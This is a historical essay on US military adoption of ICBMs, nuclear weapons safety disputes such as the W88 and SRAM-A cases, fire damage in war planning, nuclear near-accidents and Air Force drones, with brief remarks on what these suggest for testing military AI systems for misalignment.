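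Officers in the Air Research and Development Command wanted to build the Atlas missile quickly, but the Air Staff, the planners at headquarters, wanted more research first. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study* links the Air Staff's caution partly to careers, since an officer needed pilot training and command of a flying unit to reach high rank. In 1953 the two sides compromised on a plan for an operational missile by 1965. Even Gainor, who defends the Air Force's overall record, sees "bureaucratic foot dragging" in these years.

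An Air Force policy letter of September 1952 stated that missiles were not revolutionary and needed no special treatment. Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who led the research command, objected and predicted a split between a small group of missile enthusiasts and "the old fogies" who preferred aircraft. Lieutenant General Thomas White wrote a reply, tore it up, and told Partridge that he had some good points, but did not revise the letter. Neufeld suggests that White may have been more worried about the Army and Navy. Describing missiles as another kind of aircraft helped the Air Force claim responsibility for them.

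### The 1954 decision

Much of the pressure to move faster came from civilians. In October 1953 Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's assistant for research, set up a committee on long-range missiles, chaired by von Neumann. Bair writes that Gardner stacked it with people who already favored ballistic missiles, so its conclusion was not entirely independent. But the RAND physicist Bruno Augenstein reached similar technical conclusions at about the same time.

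The committee reported on February 10, 1954, that the United States could have a working ICBM within six to eight years if it reorganized the program. Von Neumann had wanted a stronger warning about Soviet missiles, but the members insisted on saying that there was too little intelligence for a definite estimate. In March the Air Force's top commanders endorsed Gardner's plan to speed up Atlas, partly because they feared losing ICBMs to the Army.

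On May 14, White, by then the vice chief of staff, gave Atlas the Air Force's highest development priority. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command and its nuclear bombers, objected strongly. He wanted to spend the money on helping the bombers get past Soviet defenses. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *White vs. LeMay* (2013), LeMay arranged in June for Power, a protégé, to take over the research command. White responded by giving the missile to a new, semi-autonomous office under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever, with its own funding and contracting authority.

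When Schriever briefed LeMay on the missile, LeMay asked how big a warhead it could carry. Schriever said one megaton, and LeMay told him to come back when it could carry something bigger than a firecracker. In a 1955 memo, LeMay proposed canceling as many missile programs as necessary to pay for more bombers.

White won partly through personnel decisions. As chief of staff in 1957, he made LeMay his deputy, which took LeMay out of Strategic Air Command and put him under White's direct supervision. White also created a badge for missile officers and sent back a list of proposed brigadier generals because it had too many bomber pilots. These steps fit Stephen Rosen's view that lasting change needs senior officers who open a promotion path. But White needed civilians like Gardner to get the program moving, which fits Barry Posen's emphasis on outside intervention.

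### Bombers or technology

In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), Beard argued that the United States could have built an ICBM considerably earlier if the Air Force's organization and beliefs had allowed it. Perry, who had worked for the Air Force and then RAND, blamed "cultural resistance, or the extreme reluctance of a bureaucracy to change itself", in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Lessons for Today*. He compared the Air Force to the US Navy of 1900, whose officers resisted a much more accurate way of firing ships' guns until President Theodore Roosevelt intervened.

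Gainor thinks the comparison is unfair. The Navy could have used the new gunnery method almost at once, while in 1954 the ICBM was five years from deployment. Gainor also argues that Beard worked backward from the shock of 1957, when a Soviet rocket launched the first satellite, and so overlooked other demands on the Air Force. The Air Force was converting from propellers to jets, rebuilding after demobilization and learning to deliver atomic bombs, all on a small budget.

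Organizations without bombers were mostly no more enthusiastic about the missile, which is evidence against attributing the delay to attachment to bombers. Vannevar Bush, who had led American weapons research during the Second World War, ridiculed the idea of an accurate nuclear missile with intercontinental range. K. T. Keller, an industrialist whom President Truman put in charge of guided missiles in 1950, concentrated on anti-aircraft missiles. In August 1952 a Pentagon committee that reviewed all the services' missiles agreed unanimously that Atlas needed more study.

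The Soviet Union assigned ballistic missiles to the army's artillery forces, but its leaders still approved an ICBM only in 1954, the same year as the Americans. That timing is perhaps Gainor's best evidence, but the Soviet case also creates a difficulty for him. The Soviets went ahead without knowing that light thermonuclear warheads were possible, and designed their first ICBM, the R-7, for a five-ton warhead. A heavy warhead evidently did not make an ICBM impossible, although it made the R-7 a poor weapon that was hard to assemble and launch.

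The winged missiles are harder for both sides to explain. Snark and Navaho had serious technical problems too, so immature technology alone doesn't explain why they received far more funding than ballistic missiles. Some reasons for preferring them were technical, since a winged missile could correct its course all the way to the target, while a ballistic one had to be aimed almost perfectly within minutes of launch. But John Lonnquest, another historian of Atlas, thought it mattered that winged missiles looked like aircraft. A wingless missile looked more like an artillery shell, which strengthened the Army's claim to it. Lynn Eden's idea of an organizational frame fits this better than the explanation that pilots were protecting their jobs, because aircraft engineers could sincerely regard the winged missile as the sensible next step.

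Timing may be the best way to separate the two accounts. If warheads were the main obstacle, interest should have risen soon after lighter ones looked possible. It rose quickly among Schriever, Gardner and the scientists, but the Air Staff kept to a slow schedule through 1953, even after the first thermonuclear test and Allen's discovery about heat. Technology and tight budgets therefore explain the period from 1947 to 1950 well, while resistance inside the Air Force probably explains some of the delay from 1951 to early 1954. It is hard to say how much, because some of the caution was reasonable and nobody had yet built a light thermonuclear bomb.

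LeMay supported Minuteman, a much better ICBM, in 1958, and Gainor takes this as a sign that LeMay's opposition to Atlas was more than cultural. But by then LeMay was deputy to White, a chief who favored missiles, so engineering may not have been his only reason for supporting Minuteman.

### Thor, Jupiter and Polaris

After a scientific panel warned in February 1955 of a possible Soviet surprise attack, the Pentagon decided to also build missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, which defense planners expected to have before the ICBM was ready. The Air Force began developing Thor, while the Army and Navy began developing Jupiter.

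The Army had no clear right to such a weapon. *Whose Role is it Anyway?* (Deveraux, 2021) finds that the Army exploited ambiguous wording in agreements of 1950 and 1954 and interpreted its responsibility for land combat very broadly. The Air Force had a similar interest in the outcome. An Army memo left behind after a 1951 meeting predicted that an Air Force without missiles would become "another Transportation Corps in 15 or 20 years".

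In November 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson gave the Air Force all surface-to-surface missiles with ranges over 200 miles, except those launched from ships. The Army tried again to win control of the longer-range missiles in 1957, when the Air Force's Thor was failing its tests, but lost once Thor flew successfully. The Air Force deployed both Thor and the Army's Jupiter in Europe and Turkey, and retired the last of them in 1963. Deveraux concludes that the Pentagon's handling of these programs strained a shrinking defense budget, held back conventional weapons and worsened relations between the services.

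Although the rivalry was partly wasteful, it lends some support to Harvey Sapolsky's defense of competition. The Navy left Jupiter to build Polaris, whose solid fuel was better suited to submarines. By 1960 submerged submarines were firing Polaris missiles. An enemy could hardly find the submarines, so the United States gained a force that was likely to survive a surprise attack. Fear of competition from the Army had also helped persuade Air Force commanders to accept Atlas.

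In all these cases, though, the services were competing for a weapon that would bring them money and a mission. Similar rivalry might speed up the purchase of military AI without leading the services to compete to study misalignment.

### The missile gap

On August 21, 1957, the Soviet Union made the first successful test of an ICBM, the R-7. Another R-7 launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages", and claimed in 1959 that a single plant had made 250 in a year. Many Americans concluded their country was far behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap".

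In 1961 the American spy satellite Corona revealed that the Soviet Union had about six ICBMs, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. The R-7 missile needed such a huge launch pad that the Soviets had built only six. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had 179 warheads on ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 20.

Once the Air Force was building ICBMs, the mistake was convenient for supporters of a large missile force, because a large Soviet threat was a reason to build more. Bair writes that the American force, originally planned at 20 to 30 missiles, eventually grew to nearly 1,000, and that the Soviet launches of 1957 affected these numbers more than anything else in the program. The Air Force had earlier been reluctant to build ICBMs, and Perry found that opponents of ballistic missiles between 1950 and 1955 cited the apparent absence of a Soviet threat as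 a reason to wait.

The other services' views also matched their interests. Army and Navy leaders argued that being able to destroy Soviet cities was enough and that anything more was "overkill". In 1960 the Navy proposed moving the whole nuclear deterrent to sea, and suggested that 45 missile submarines would nearly meet the need. The Army wanted the savings for land forces.

This evidence does not prove that officials distorted intelligence to win money. The Soviets had tested an ICBM first, and Khrushchev lied about how many he had. Politicians had their own reasons to believe him. President Eisenhower learned from Corona's first pictures in August 1960 that the Soviet lead was an illusion, but kept them secret to protect the satellite, so the public debate continued without them.

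A better test of bias is to compare the estimates that Air Force, Army and Navy intelligence officers made from the same secret evidence. If the Air Force's estimates were consistently far higher, its interest in a large missile force would be a likely cause. If all three services overestimated by similar amounts, poor information would be a better explanation.

### Deployment before development was finished

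The Air Force built Atlas quickly partly through concurrency, which usually means starting to produce and deploy a weapon before its developers have finished it. Keller had already done something similar with the Army's Redstone missile. Gainor uses the word to mean developing backup systems in parallel, which the ICBM program also did by building a second ICBM, Titan, in case Atlas failed. The two practices have nearly opposite effects on risk, since a backup protects against a bad design while early deployment exposes crews to any flaws that remain.

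In November 1954 White made an operational missile the immediate goal, so production became as urgent as research. Atlas failed its first two flights in 1957 and did not complete a full-range flight until August 1958. Operational versions were still failing some tests in 1959, and the first three missiles went on alert in California that September. Atlas took about five years to go from top priority to deployment, while the F-102, an ordinary jet fighter, took ten.

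The early missiles were hard to handle safely. Atlas burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which crews had to keep at 280 degrees below zero and load just before launch. Gainor describes liquid-fueled missiles as dangerous and complicated to fuel. Titan II's fuels could stay in the missile at room temperature, but they were very corrosive. The first Atlas missiles also lay above ground in containers called "coffins", which left them more exposed to attack than missiles in underground silos.

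Most of the hazards came from the liquid fuel, so a slower program would have faced many of them too, but concurrency probably made them harder to manage. The Air Force was training crews and building bases while the design was still changing, and the Atlas D, E and F did not all use the same kind of site or launch procedure. Problems with construction and fueling delayed full deployment until 1962.

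Minuteman, which went on alert that October, avoided the fueling hazard because its solid fuel was already inside. Crews could also launch it immediately, and the Air Force could deploy it in much larger numbers. Officers could therefore support the safer missile without giving up any performance they valued, so Minuteman does not test the prediction that they resist safety measures that reduce that performance.

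LeMay had warned that Atlas would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field". He had an interest in saying so, and he also put missiles last among his command's funding priorities, which would have denied Atlas that experience. But problems with the early missiles partly confirmed his warning. An officer who stands to lose from a new weapon has a good reason to look for its faults, and some of the faults he finds will be real. If a fighter pilot objects that an autonomous aircraft is unsafe, the Air Force should test the aircraft before it dismisses the objection as self-interested.

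## Nuclear weapons safety reviews and war-planning archives

In 1983, officials chose the explosive for the W88, a nuclear warhead for the Navy's submarines. They could have used one that is very hard to set off by accident, but they chose a more powerful and more sensitive one. Congress later commissioned a review and published the unclassified part, which shows how much range, or how many warheads, the Navy would have given up by using the safer explosive.

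### Two kinds of explosive

In most nuclear warheads, a shell of ordinary chemical explosive surrounds a plutonium core, called the pit, and crushes it to start the nuclear reaction. If the shell detonates by accident, it will probably scatter plutonium dust without causing a nuclear explosion. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the dust from one warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometers, and published estimates of the cleanup cost start at about half a billion dollars. A fire that burned the plutonium without detonating the explosive would contaminate only about one square kilometer.

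The physicists Sidney Drell (the panel's chair), John Foster and Charles Townes wrote the review. They strongly emphasized insensitive high explosive, which resists heat, shock and impact. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes 1990), an extract published separately, compares insensitive and conventional explosives.

| Measure | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
|---|---|---|
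| Smallest charge that sets it off | About a thousandth of an ounce | More than 4 ounces |
| Diameter below which a detonation dies out | About 0.1 inch | 0.5 inch |
| Shock pressure that sets it off | About 20 kilobars | About 90 kilobars |
| Impact speed that sets it off | About 100 miles per hour | 1,200 to 1,300 miles per hour |

A crashing airplane easily exceeds 100 miles per hour but rarely reaches 1,200. The drawback of insensitive explosive is that it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a designer needs about one and a half times the weight to get the same energy.

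In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee strongly recommended insensitive explosive for all future nuclear weapons. In 1983 the Defense and Energy Departments agreed to use it in new weapons unless the design or operational requirements ruled it out. That exception allowed the W88 warhead to be built without it. By the beginning of 1990 only a quarter of the stockpile had the safer explosive.

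### The price of a safer missile

The Navy wanted the W88 for its Trident II (D5) missile, which would carry eight warheads over the longest possible range. The panel said the Navy could have made room for insensitive explosive by accepting a modestly lower explosive yield for each warhead, giving up perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range, or carrying seven warheads instead of eight.

None of these was trivial. A submarine survives by hiding in a large area of ocean, and the area from which it can reach a target grows roughly with the square of its missiles' range. Cutting the range to 90 percent would shrink that area to about 81 percent. Carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight would have reduced the load of a submarine with 24 missiles from 192 warheads to 168.

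The missile's third-stage motor added to the danger. To fit three stages inside a submarine's hull, the designers put the warheads in a ring around this motor instead of on top of it. The motor's high-energy propellant can detonate, and the fragments could hit the warheads from the side. A safer propellant was available that takes more than 350 ounces of explosive to detonate, if it can detonate at all, while the high-energy propellant takes about a thousandth of an ounce. Both catch fire about equally easily.

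Using the safer propellant in the D5's third stage would have reduced the missile's range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, less than 4 percent of the maximum. These figures imply a maximum range of more than 3,750 nautical miles, so the 10 percent loss from the safer explosive would have been at least 375. The D5 used neither, although the safer propellant would have reduced its range much less than the safer explosive.

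Engineers could calculate these losses fairly precisely, but not the danger. The chance that a motor accident scatters plutonium is the chance that the motor detonates multiplied by the chance that the detonation sets off a warhead's explosive. If, hypothetically, one loading operation in 100,000 ended with a motor detonating, and one such detonation in ten set off a warhead, the risk would be one in a million per loading. Drell's panel wanted analysts to estimate both probabilities before anyone judged the trade-off, and complained that some weapons still lacked the data for a credible safety analysis.

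### The argument from isolation

In 1983, officials considered the safety advantage of insensitive explosive minor "to the point of insignificance" because the Navy handles and deploys its missiles far from the public. This argument was reasonable, since submarines patrol far from any town. Aircraft were involved in about 84 percent of serious nuclear weapons accidents, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a brief for the activist group Tri-Valley CAREs.

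The panel answered that submarines have to load their missiles in port, and that the Navy loaded them with the warheads already attached. Attaching the warheads after the missile was in its tube would eliminate this particular danger. The panel also had information that officials lacked in 1983. New three-dimensional computer models showed that, for some warheads in the stockpile, an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely than designers had believed. Arms control treaties would probably reduce the number of warheads on each missile, and a D5 with fewer warheads and every safety feature could fly farther than the existing one.

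The panel asked for a national review of whether to redesign the missile and its W88 warhead while production was stopped, but it did not declare the W88 unsafe. Production had stopped because the plant that made the plutonium pits had shut down.

The panel also found that the people who reviewed a weapon's safety often worked for the service that wanted it. That service always chaired the weapon's two main joint safety groups, and most of their members usually reported to it. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee whose members included two-star officers, which the panel called a "career threatening" conflict of interest. The panel proposed independent "red teams" to look for flaws in each weapon, with direct access to the secretaries of defense and energy if a dispute could not be settled at lower levels. It also wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a system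 was safe.

The Navy soon stopped loading missiles with their warheads attached. According to Mello, Drell said this left "no worry" about a warhead exploding at the dock. But the Navy kept the explosive and the propellant. In May 1993 John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, told a House panel that putting insensitive explosive in the W88 was not worth the cost of more than $3 billion. Eight days later Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile program, told a Senate committee that there would be "no gain in safety."

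Deutch's argument is easier to accept than Mitchell's. The new loading procedure had removed the most worrying accident, but the panel's figures strongly suggest that the safer explosive would have made a difference in some others. Deutch's argument rested on a judgment about cost that somebody with no ties to the Navy could share. Drell himself came to oppose redesigning the warhead. He and Bob Peurifoy, an engineer from Sandia National Laboratories, argued that a new design would need nuclear tests, and that a ban on testing would do more for the world's safety. They suggested changes outside the nuclear device instead, such as a blast shield around the motor.

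The loading procedure is more revealing than the explosive because changing it did not reduce range, yield or the number of warheads. Yet the Navy changed it only after outsiders had raised the problem. The change may have added some time in port, but an aversion to losing performance doesn't explain the delay very well. A likelier explanation is that officials had decided in 1983 that the danger was insignificant, so nobody had much reason to look for ways to reduce it, even ones that required little sacrifice.

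Organizational interests could also lead offices to exaggerate a danger. As the Cold War ended, the weapons laboratories were losing their main job of designing new warheads, and Mello accused them of promoting safety to protect their funding. This fits the prediction that offices will promote risks that bring them money. But Mello was also an advocate, arguing against new weapons work of any kind.

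### Refurbishment and the W93

The W88 warhead still has conventional explosive. In 2014 the Navy's missile chief, Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, called replacing the aging explosive a practical way to keep the warhead in service into the late 2030s, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Weapons Council Debating Expanding Scope of W88 Alt 370* (2014). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds American warheads, did the work and announced in December 2025 that it had finished the last upgraded W88 (NNSA, 2025). The upgrade included new firing electronics, better protection against lightning and fresh explosive, also conventional.

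According to Physics Today's *Take your pick a new warhead or a new program of record*, experts think the Navy's next warhead, the W93, will probably use insensitive explosive, partly because each D5 missile now carries only four or five warheads and has room for bulkier ones. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the W93 will use it. In its fact sheet, NNSA (2023) promised modern technologies to improve safety but did not name the explosive.

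Los Alamos expects the W93 warhead to enter service in the mid-2030s (Spivey, *Full ahead for the W93*, 2025). The program entered engineering and manufacturing development in 2026 (Seapower, *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development*, 2026). NNSA expects its spending on the warhead to rise from $807 million to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2027 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*).

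If the schedule holds and the reports about the explosive are right, the Navy will start adopting the safer explosive about fifty years after rejecting it, and after the Navy stopped needing eight warheads on a missile. This is what one would expect if officers discount risks whose remedies reduce performance. But a careful planner with no stake in the outcome might also have waited until the remedy meant little loss of performance, so we can't tell from the W88 alone whether self-interest or sound judgment explains the delay.

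### The SRAM-A missile

The Air Force's Strategic Air Command carried the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile, on its bombers. The command kept some loaded bombers on the ground, ready to take off within minutes. Engineers worried that a bomber might catch fire during an engine-start drill, or that another airplane might crash into it. A fire could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

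A 1968 Pentagon standard required the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in an accident to be no more than one in a million. In 1972 Sandia's engineers developed a system that met the standard by isolating the firing circuit behind two switches, called strong links. Each switch has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, so if the switches fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million. The system also has a weak link, a part that the warhead needs in order to fire and that heat destroys before the strong links can fail. The warhead on the SRAM-A missile lacked this system.

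*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by a retired Sandia safety engineer, reports that by the end of 1973 Peurifoy had concluded that the older weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk and needed the new system. Some of the first resistance came from within Sandia. At a meeting of top managers in February 1974, two vice presidents objected that proposing a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect. They also argued that newer weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on challenging research.

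That November, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the warning in a letter to Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw nuclear weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission. Fowler proposed retiring, replacing or retrofitting the weapons over ten years. Until then, he wanted the military to keep them on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Stevens describes the response as mostly delay through demands for detailed studies. When Graves and a senior Pentagon official visited Sandia, engineers showed them weapon parts that had been exposed to fire and crushing, and both men reportedly reacted angrily.

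In 1979 the Pentagon endorsed safer weapons in principle, but it preferred to wait for replacements and would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with new production. It accepted two of the proposed retrofit programs, asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and recommended excluding 17 others.

Even weapons with the new system didn't always get its full benefit. The Air Force wanted to put the B61-5, the first bomb with the system, on the older F-4 fighter, which lacked some of the necessary equipment. It therefore had Sandia add a switch that bypassed one of the bomb's two safety components, and proposed to leave the bypass on whenever the airplane was on alert. F-4s had recently had several electrical faults, one of which had operated a safety component in a bomb. Sandia objected, but a review recommended approving the Air Force's rules. Stevens thinks Sandia dropped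 the matter partly because the F-4 was about to lose its nuclear mission.

In February 1988 Peurifoy invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, a senior committee of defense and energy officials, to a briefing on the older weapons, but got no reply. Sandia's president later softened a draft letter to the Energy Department about the SRAM-A, sent it to a less senior official, and also got no reply. In April 1989, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague. He heard Peurifoy's briefing and asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, had heard it. This led to briefings for Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, and that fall officials commissioned a special safety study.

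On May 25, 1990, the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the SRAM-A on alert. Cheney took it off the alert bombers on June 8, before the study was complete. The study concluded in July that the missile's safety was inadequate, and in December Cheney made the removal permanent.

The missile stayed on alert for more than 15 years after Fowler's letter but only two weeks after the newspaper story. Publicity probably hastened the decision, which fits the prediction that risks borne by outsiders get attention under outside pressure. But the Cold War was also ending, which made keeping the missile on alert less valuable, and Cheney had already heard the warnings. Stevens worked on the safety system and took part in the dispute, so his account of his opponents' motives calls for some caution, but Drell's panel confirmed that warnings had been given repeatedly since 1974.

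The managers who resisted at Sandia did so out of professional pride and because they preferred new research to repairs. Theories about a service's core mission would not have predicted these motives, since the managers had no bombers to protect.

### Fire damage in nuclear war plans

Officials at least knew about the dangers of the SRAM-A. But for decades American war planners left fire out of their damage estimates, even though fire had destroyed much of Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima. This omission led Eden to the idea of the organizational frame in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

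Eden used archives and interviews to reconstruct the work of the little-known offices that made the damage estimates. Presidential directives on nuclear war planning left the military much freedom over details, and Eden judged that political leaders had not closely guided the damage calculations. Civilian direction is therefore a weak explanation for the omission.

Her own explanation begins in the Second World War. American air planners focused on destroying particular factories and installations with high explosives, so they recruited people who understood how blast damages structures. After the war, such experts measured blast at nuclear tests and used the results to develop standard methods for war planners. Each round of research made blast easier to predict. People who studied fire mostly worked elsewhere, and planners came to regard fire as unpredictable.

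Eden concluded that planners had seriously understated the damage. For higher-yield weapons in or near cities, she expected fire to cause destruction significantly farther out than blast, though how much farther would depend on the details of the attack. She thought this would hold in most weather, including most rain, fog and snow. Even a modest difference in distance matters because area grows with the square of the radius. For example, if fire reached one and a half times as far as blast, it would destroy 2.25 times the area. A president relying on the blast figures would badly underestimate how many people an attack would kill.

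One objection is that planners were right to leave out fire damage because nobody could reliably calculate it until the 1980s, when the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed new methods. Blast follows fairly regular laws, while fire depends on factors like building materials and the weather.

The objection is much stronger for the 1950s than for 1992, when the Pentagon decided not to reconsider fire damage even though Brode's methods were available. But some specialists still rejected those methods. These specialists modeled fire spreading from place to place, so their results depended on many local details. Brode's group treated the whole burning region as one system, in which a mass fire behaves more regularly. Eden found Brode's group more convincing, partly because its results agreed with historical fires. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson replied that Brode's claims were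 highly contested, and wondered whether his computer models relied on adjustable factors that nobody had tested under such conditions. Eden acknowledged that she had treated an open dispute as settled and that the physicists she trusted might be wrong.

Technical uncertainty can also result from an organization's earlier choices. The military funded decades of research on blast and much less on fire, so by the 1980s it knew more about blast. If a military today spends heavily on measuring the accuracy of its AI systems and very little on testing them for misalignment, it may later be able to measure only accuracy well enough to write a requirement for it.

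Knowing whether British or Soviet planners, who had different wartime experience, included fire would help test Eden's explanation. Her explanation would be stronger if they did, but the physics would look more important if they all left it out. Eden asked a few retired Russian generals, but their answers became less clear when she pressed for details.

### Near-accidents and what organizations learn from them

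In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined how the US military handled its nuclear close calls. He used declassified files and interviews to test two theories. High reliability theory holds that organizations can run dangerous technology very safely if they make safety a priority, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene.

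Sagan found many dangerous incidents that had received little attention. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots who believed war had begun prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

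Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. In November 1979, data from a training exercise again appeared on live warning screens, this time as a massive Soviet attack, at the headquarters of North American air defense. The two incidents had different technical causes, but the first had already shown that test data could be mistaken for an attack.

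Backups sometimes created dangers of their own. In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 armed with hydrogen bombs circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had broken down. In January 1968, one of these planes caught fire and crashed a few miles from the Thule base. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, the command would have seen what looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Each added backup raises the chance that at least one will work, but that probability doesn't account for the accidents that the backups themselves can cause.

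Sagan concluded that normal accidents theory fitted the evidence better, largely because of how the organizations reported failures. Operators who admitted mistakes risked punishment, and commanders had reasons to blame the operators instead of a procedure the commanders had approved. Secrecy kept incidents from outsiders, and often from other units that could have learned from them. Official accounts tended to emphasize that the safeguards had worked. These incentives apply to almost any failure, including one that threatens a service's core mission, so Sagan's findings suggest that a military can neglect a risk it sincerely wants to avoid.

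No American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, as defenders of the military's record point out. That is an impressive achievement, and Drell's panel praised the services for their care and professionalism, but it is weak evidence that weapons meet a one-in-a-million standard. Mello counted 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, which for 32 accidents is about 9 percent per accident. The accidents differed too much for this to be more than a rough guide, but it shows why engineers also need reports of failures that nearly became disasters, which people have the most reason to keep quiet about.

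## Case studies of military drones

In April 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained in a speech that the Air Force had refused in 1992, when he ran the CIA, to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft. His complaint fits a common story about military drones, in which the pilots who run the Air Force held drones back to protect their jobs until the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq left them no choice.

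The evidence that the Air Force resisted drones is mixed, although theories of bureaucratic politics would predict resistance because manned flight was the service's core mission. Drones also brought dangers that AI systems share, such as unreliable equipment, insecure data links and harm to civilians. The military services began to deal with some of these dangers much sooner than others.

### Did pilots hold drones back?

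Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, looked for pilot resistance to drones in declassified documents and interviews covering roughly 1960 to 2000, and found none "of any consequence". During the Vietnam War, the Air Force flew more than 3,400 combat missions with the Lightning Bug, a jet-powered reconnaissance drone. In the early 1970s, nearly all of the Pentagon's research requests for such aircraft came from the Air Force. Even in 1992, the year of Gates's complaint, the service was developing a reconnaissance drone with the Navy, and it kept arguing for the drone for four months after the Navy pulled out in 1993.

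Ehrhard said in a 2010 talk that the Air Force contributed two-thirds of American spending on drones from 1954 to 2000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished*. His paper puts the share at "more than 60 percent", but only by counting drones that the Air Force developed and flew for the National Reconnaissance Office, a secret intelligence agency. Intelligence budgets supplied more than 40 percent of the money, twice as much as the next largest contributor. This implies that no military service paid much more than a fifth of the total from its own budget.

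A military service is more likely to support a drone when another agency pays for it. The Air Force took over airborne reconnaissance from the intelligence agency in 1974, and by 1979 it had disbanded its drone units while keeping the U-2 spy plane. Ehrhard, however, blames the drones' shortcomings. They were expensive and hard to recover, and before satellite navigation they could not determine their position cheaply and accurately. Stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and satellites did similar jobs better.

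Whitmore (2017), an Air Force officer who had flown drones, disagrees in *Lightning in a Bottle*, attributing both the rise and the fall of the Lightning Bug to culture, particularly a struggle between the bomber and fighter commands. The bomber command had operated the drone in Vietnam, but the fighter command emerged from the war dominant.

Ehrhard was an assistant to the Air Force's chief of staff when his paper came out, and an institute founded by the Air Force Association published it. He therefore had some reason to defend the service, although the research came from his earlier doctoral dissertation. He was also testing only the narrow claim that pilots protected their jobs. His evidence suggests a different bias, that officers preferred weapons to support equipment. During the budget cuts after the Cold War, one senior fighter pilot said the service couldn't afford "anything but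 shooters". Drones of that period mostly took pictures, so they would have ranked low even among officers who didn't care whether an aircraft had a pilot.

### The Predator

The Predator, a slow drone that could circle over one area for a day, came from outside the military services. The Joint Staff wanted continuous surveillance of the former Yugoslavia, and civilian officials pushed the drone through with almost no input from the services. It first flew in July 1994 and was flying over the Balkans a year later. The Air Force and the Navy both declined to operate it there, so an Army-led unit did.

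General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, set out to win the Predator for his service. He saw that Congress supported it, and he thought airmen should fly it. He also worried that the Army, which was crashing its own Hunter drones at an alarming rate, would get the Predator and ruin it. In August 1995 he formed a Predator squadron, months before the Pentagon chose a service to run the drone. In this case, pilots' pride in flying helped the drone, and so did rivalry with the Army, which had also helped the Atlas missile.

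Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at RAND, studied the Predator's history and concluded that competing cultural norms explain the Air Force's "uneven and halting" use of it. Her conclusion accounts for both the refusal of early 1995 and the enthusiasm a few months later. It may be too flexible, since a researcher who can choose among several norms will usually find one that fits. Lee argues that culture can be a testable cause, but a single program offers few chances to separate its effect from those of funding and wartime demand. Congress, for example, routinely gave the Air Force more money for Predators than it had requested.

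War also hastened the arming of the Predator. The Air Force was already testing missiles on it in 2001, and the Bush administration wanted armed Predators hunting Osama bin Laden by early that fall. Whittle (2022) writes that armed Predators were in Uzbekistan three days after the attacks of September 11. He also describes several supporters of the Predator inside the Air Force, including Big Safari, a little-known office that buys special equipment quickly. The effects of outside pressure and inside support are hard to separate because each made the other more effective.

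### Promotion for drone crews

A service can buy drones and still hold back the people who fly them. *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Spinetta, 2013) reports that the promotion rate to major for drone officers fell from 96 to 78 percent in five years, while the rates in other fields stayed between 91 and 96 percent.

At higher ranks, a shortage of commands held drone pilots back. A pilot who wants to become a general normally has to command a wing, a unit of several squadrons. Spinetta counted 26 wing commands for fighter pilots and one for drone pilots, and only fighter pilots had ever held the drone command. The Air Force then had 54 fighter squadrons, or about two for each fighter command. The drone wing had eight squadrons, and Spinetta lists about six more in wings that mainly flew other aircraft. At the fighter pilots' ratio, these roughly 14 drone squadrons would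 have provided nearly seven wing commands.

In 2012, an officer who had flown only drones could not qualify for command. The board that chose commanders had no category for drones, and the other categories required at least 50 recent hours in the right kind of crewed aircraft.

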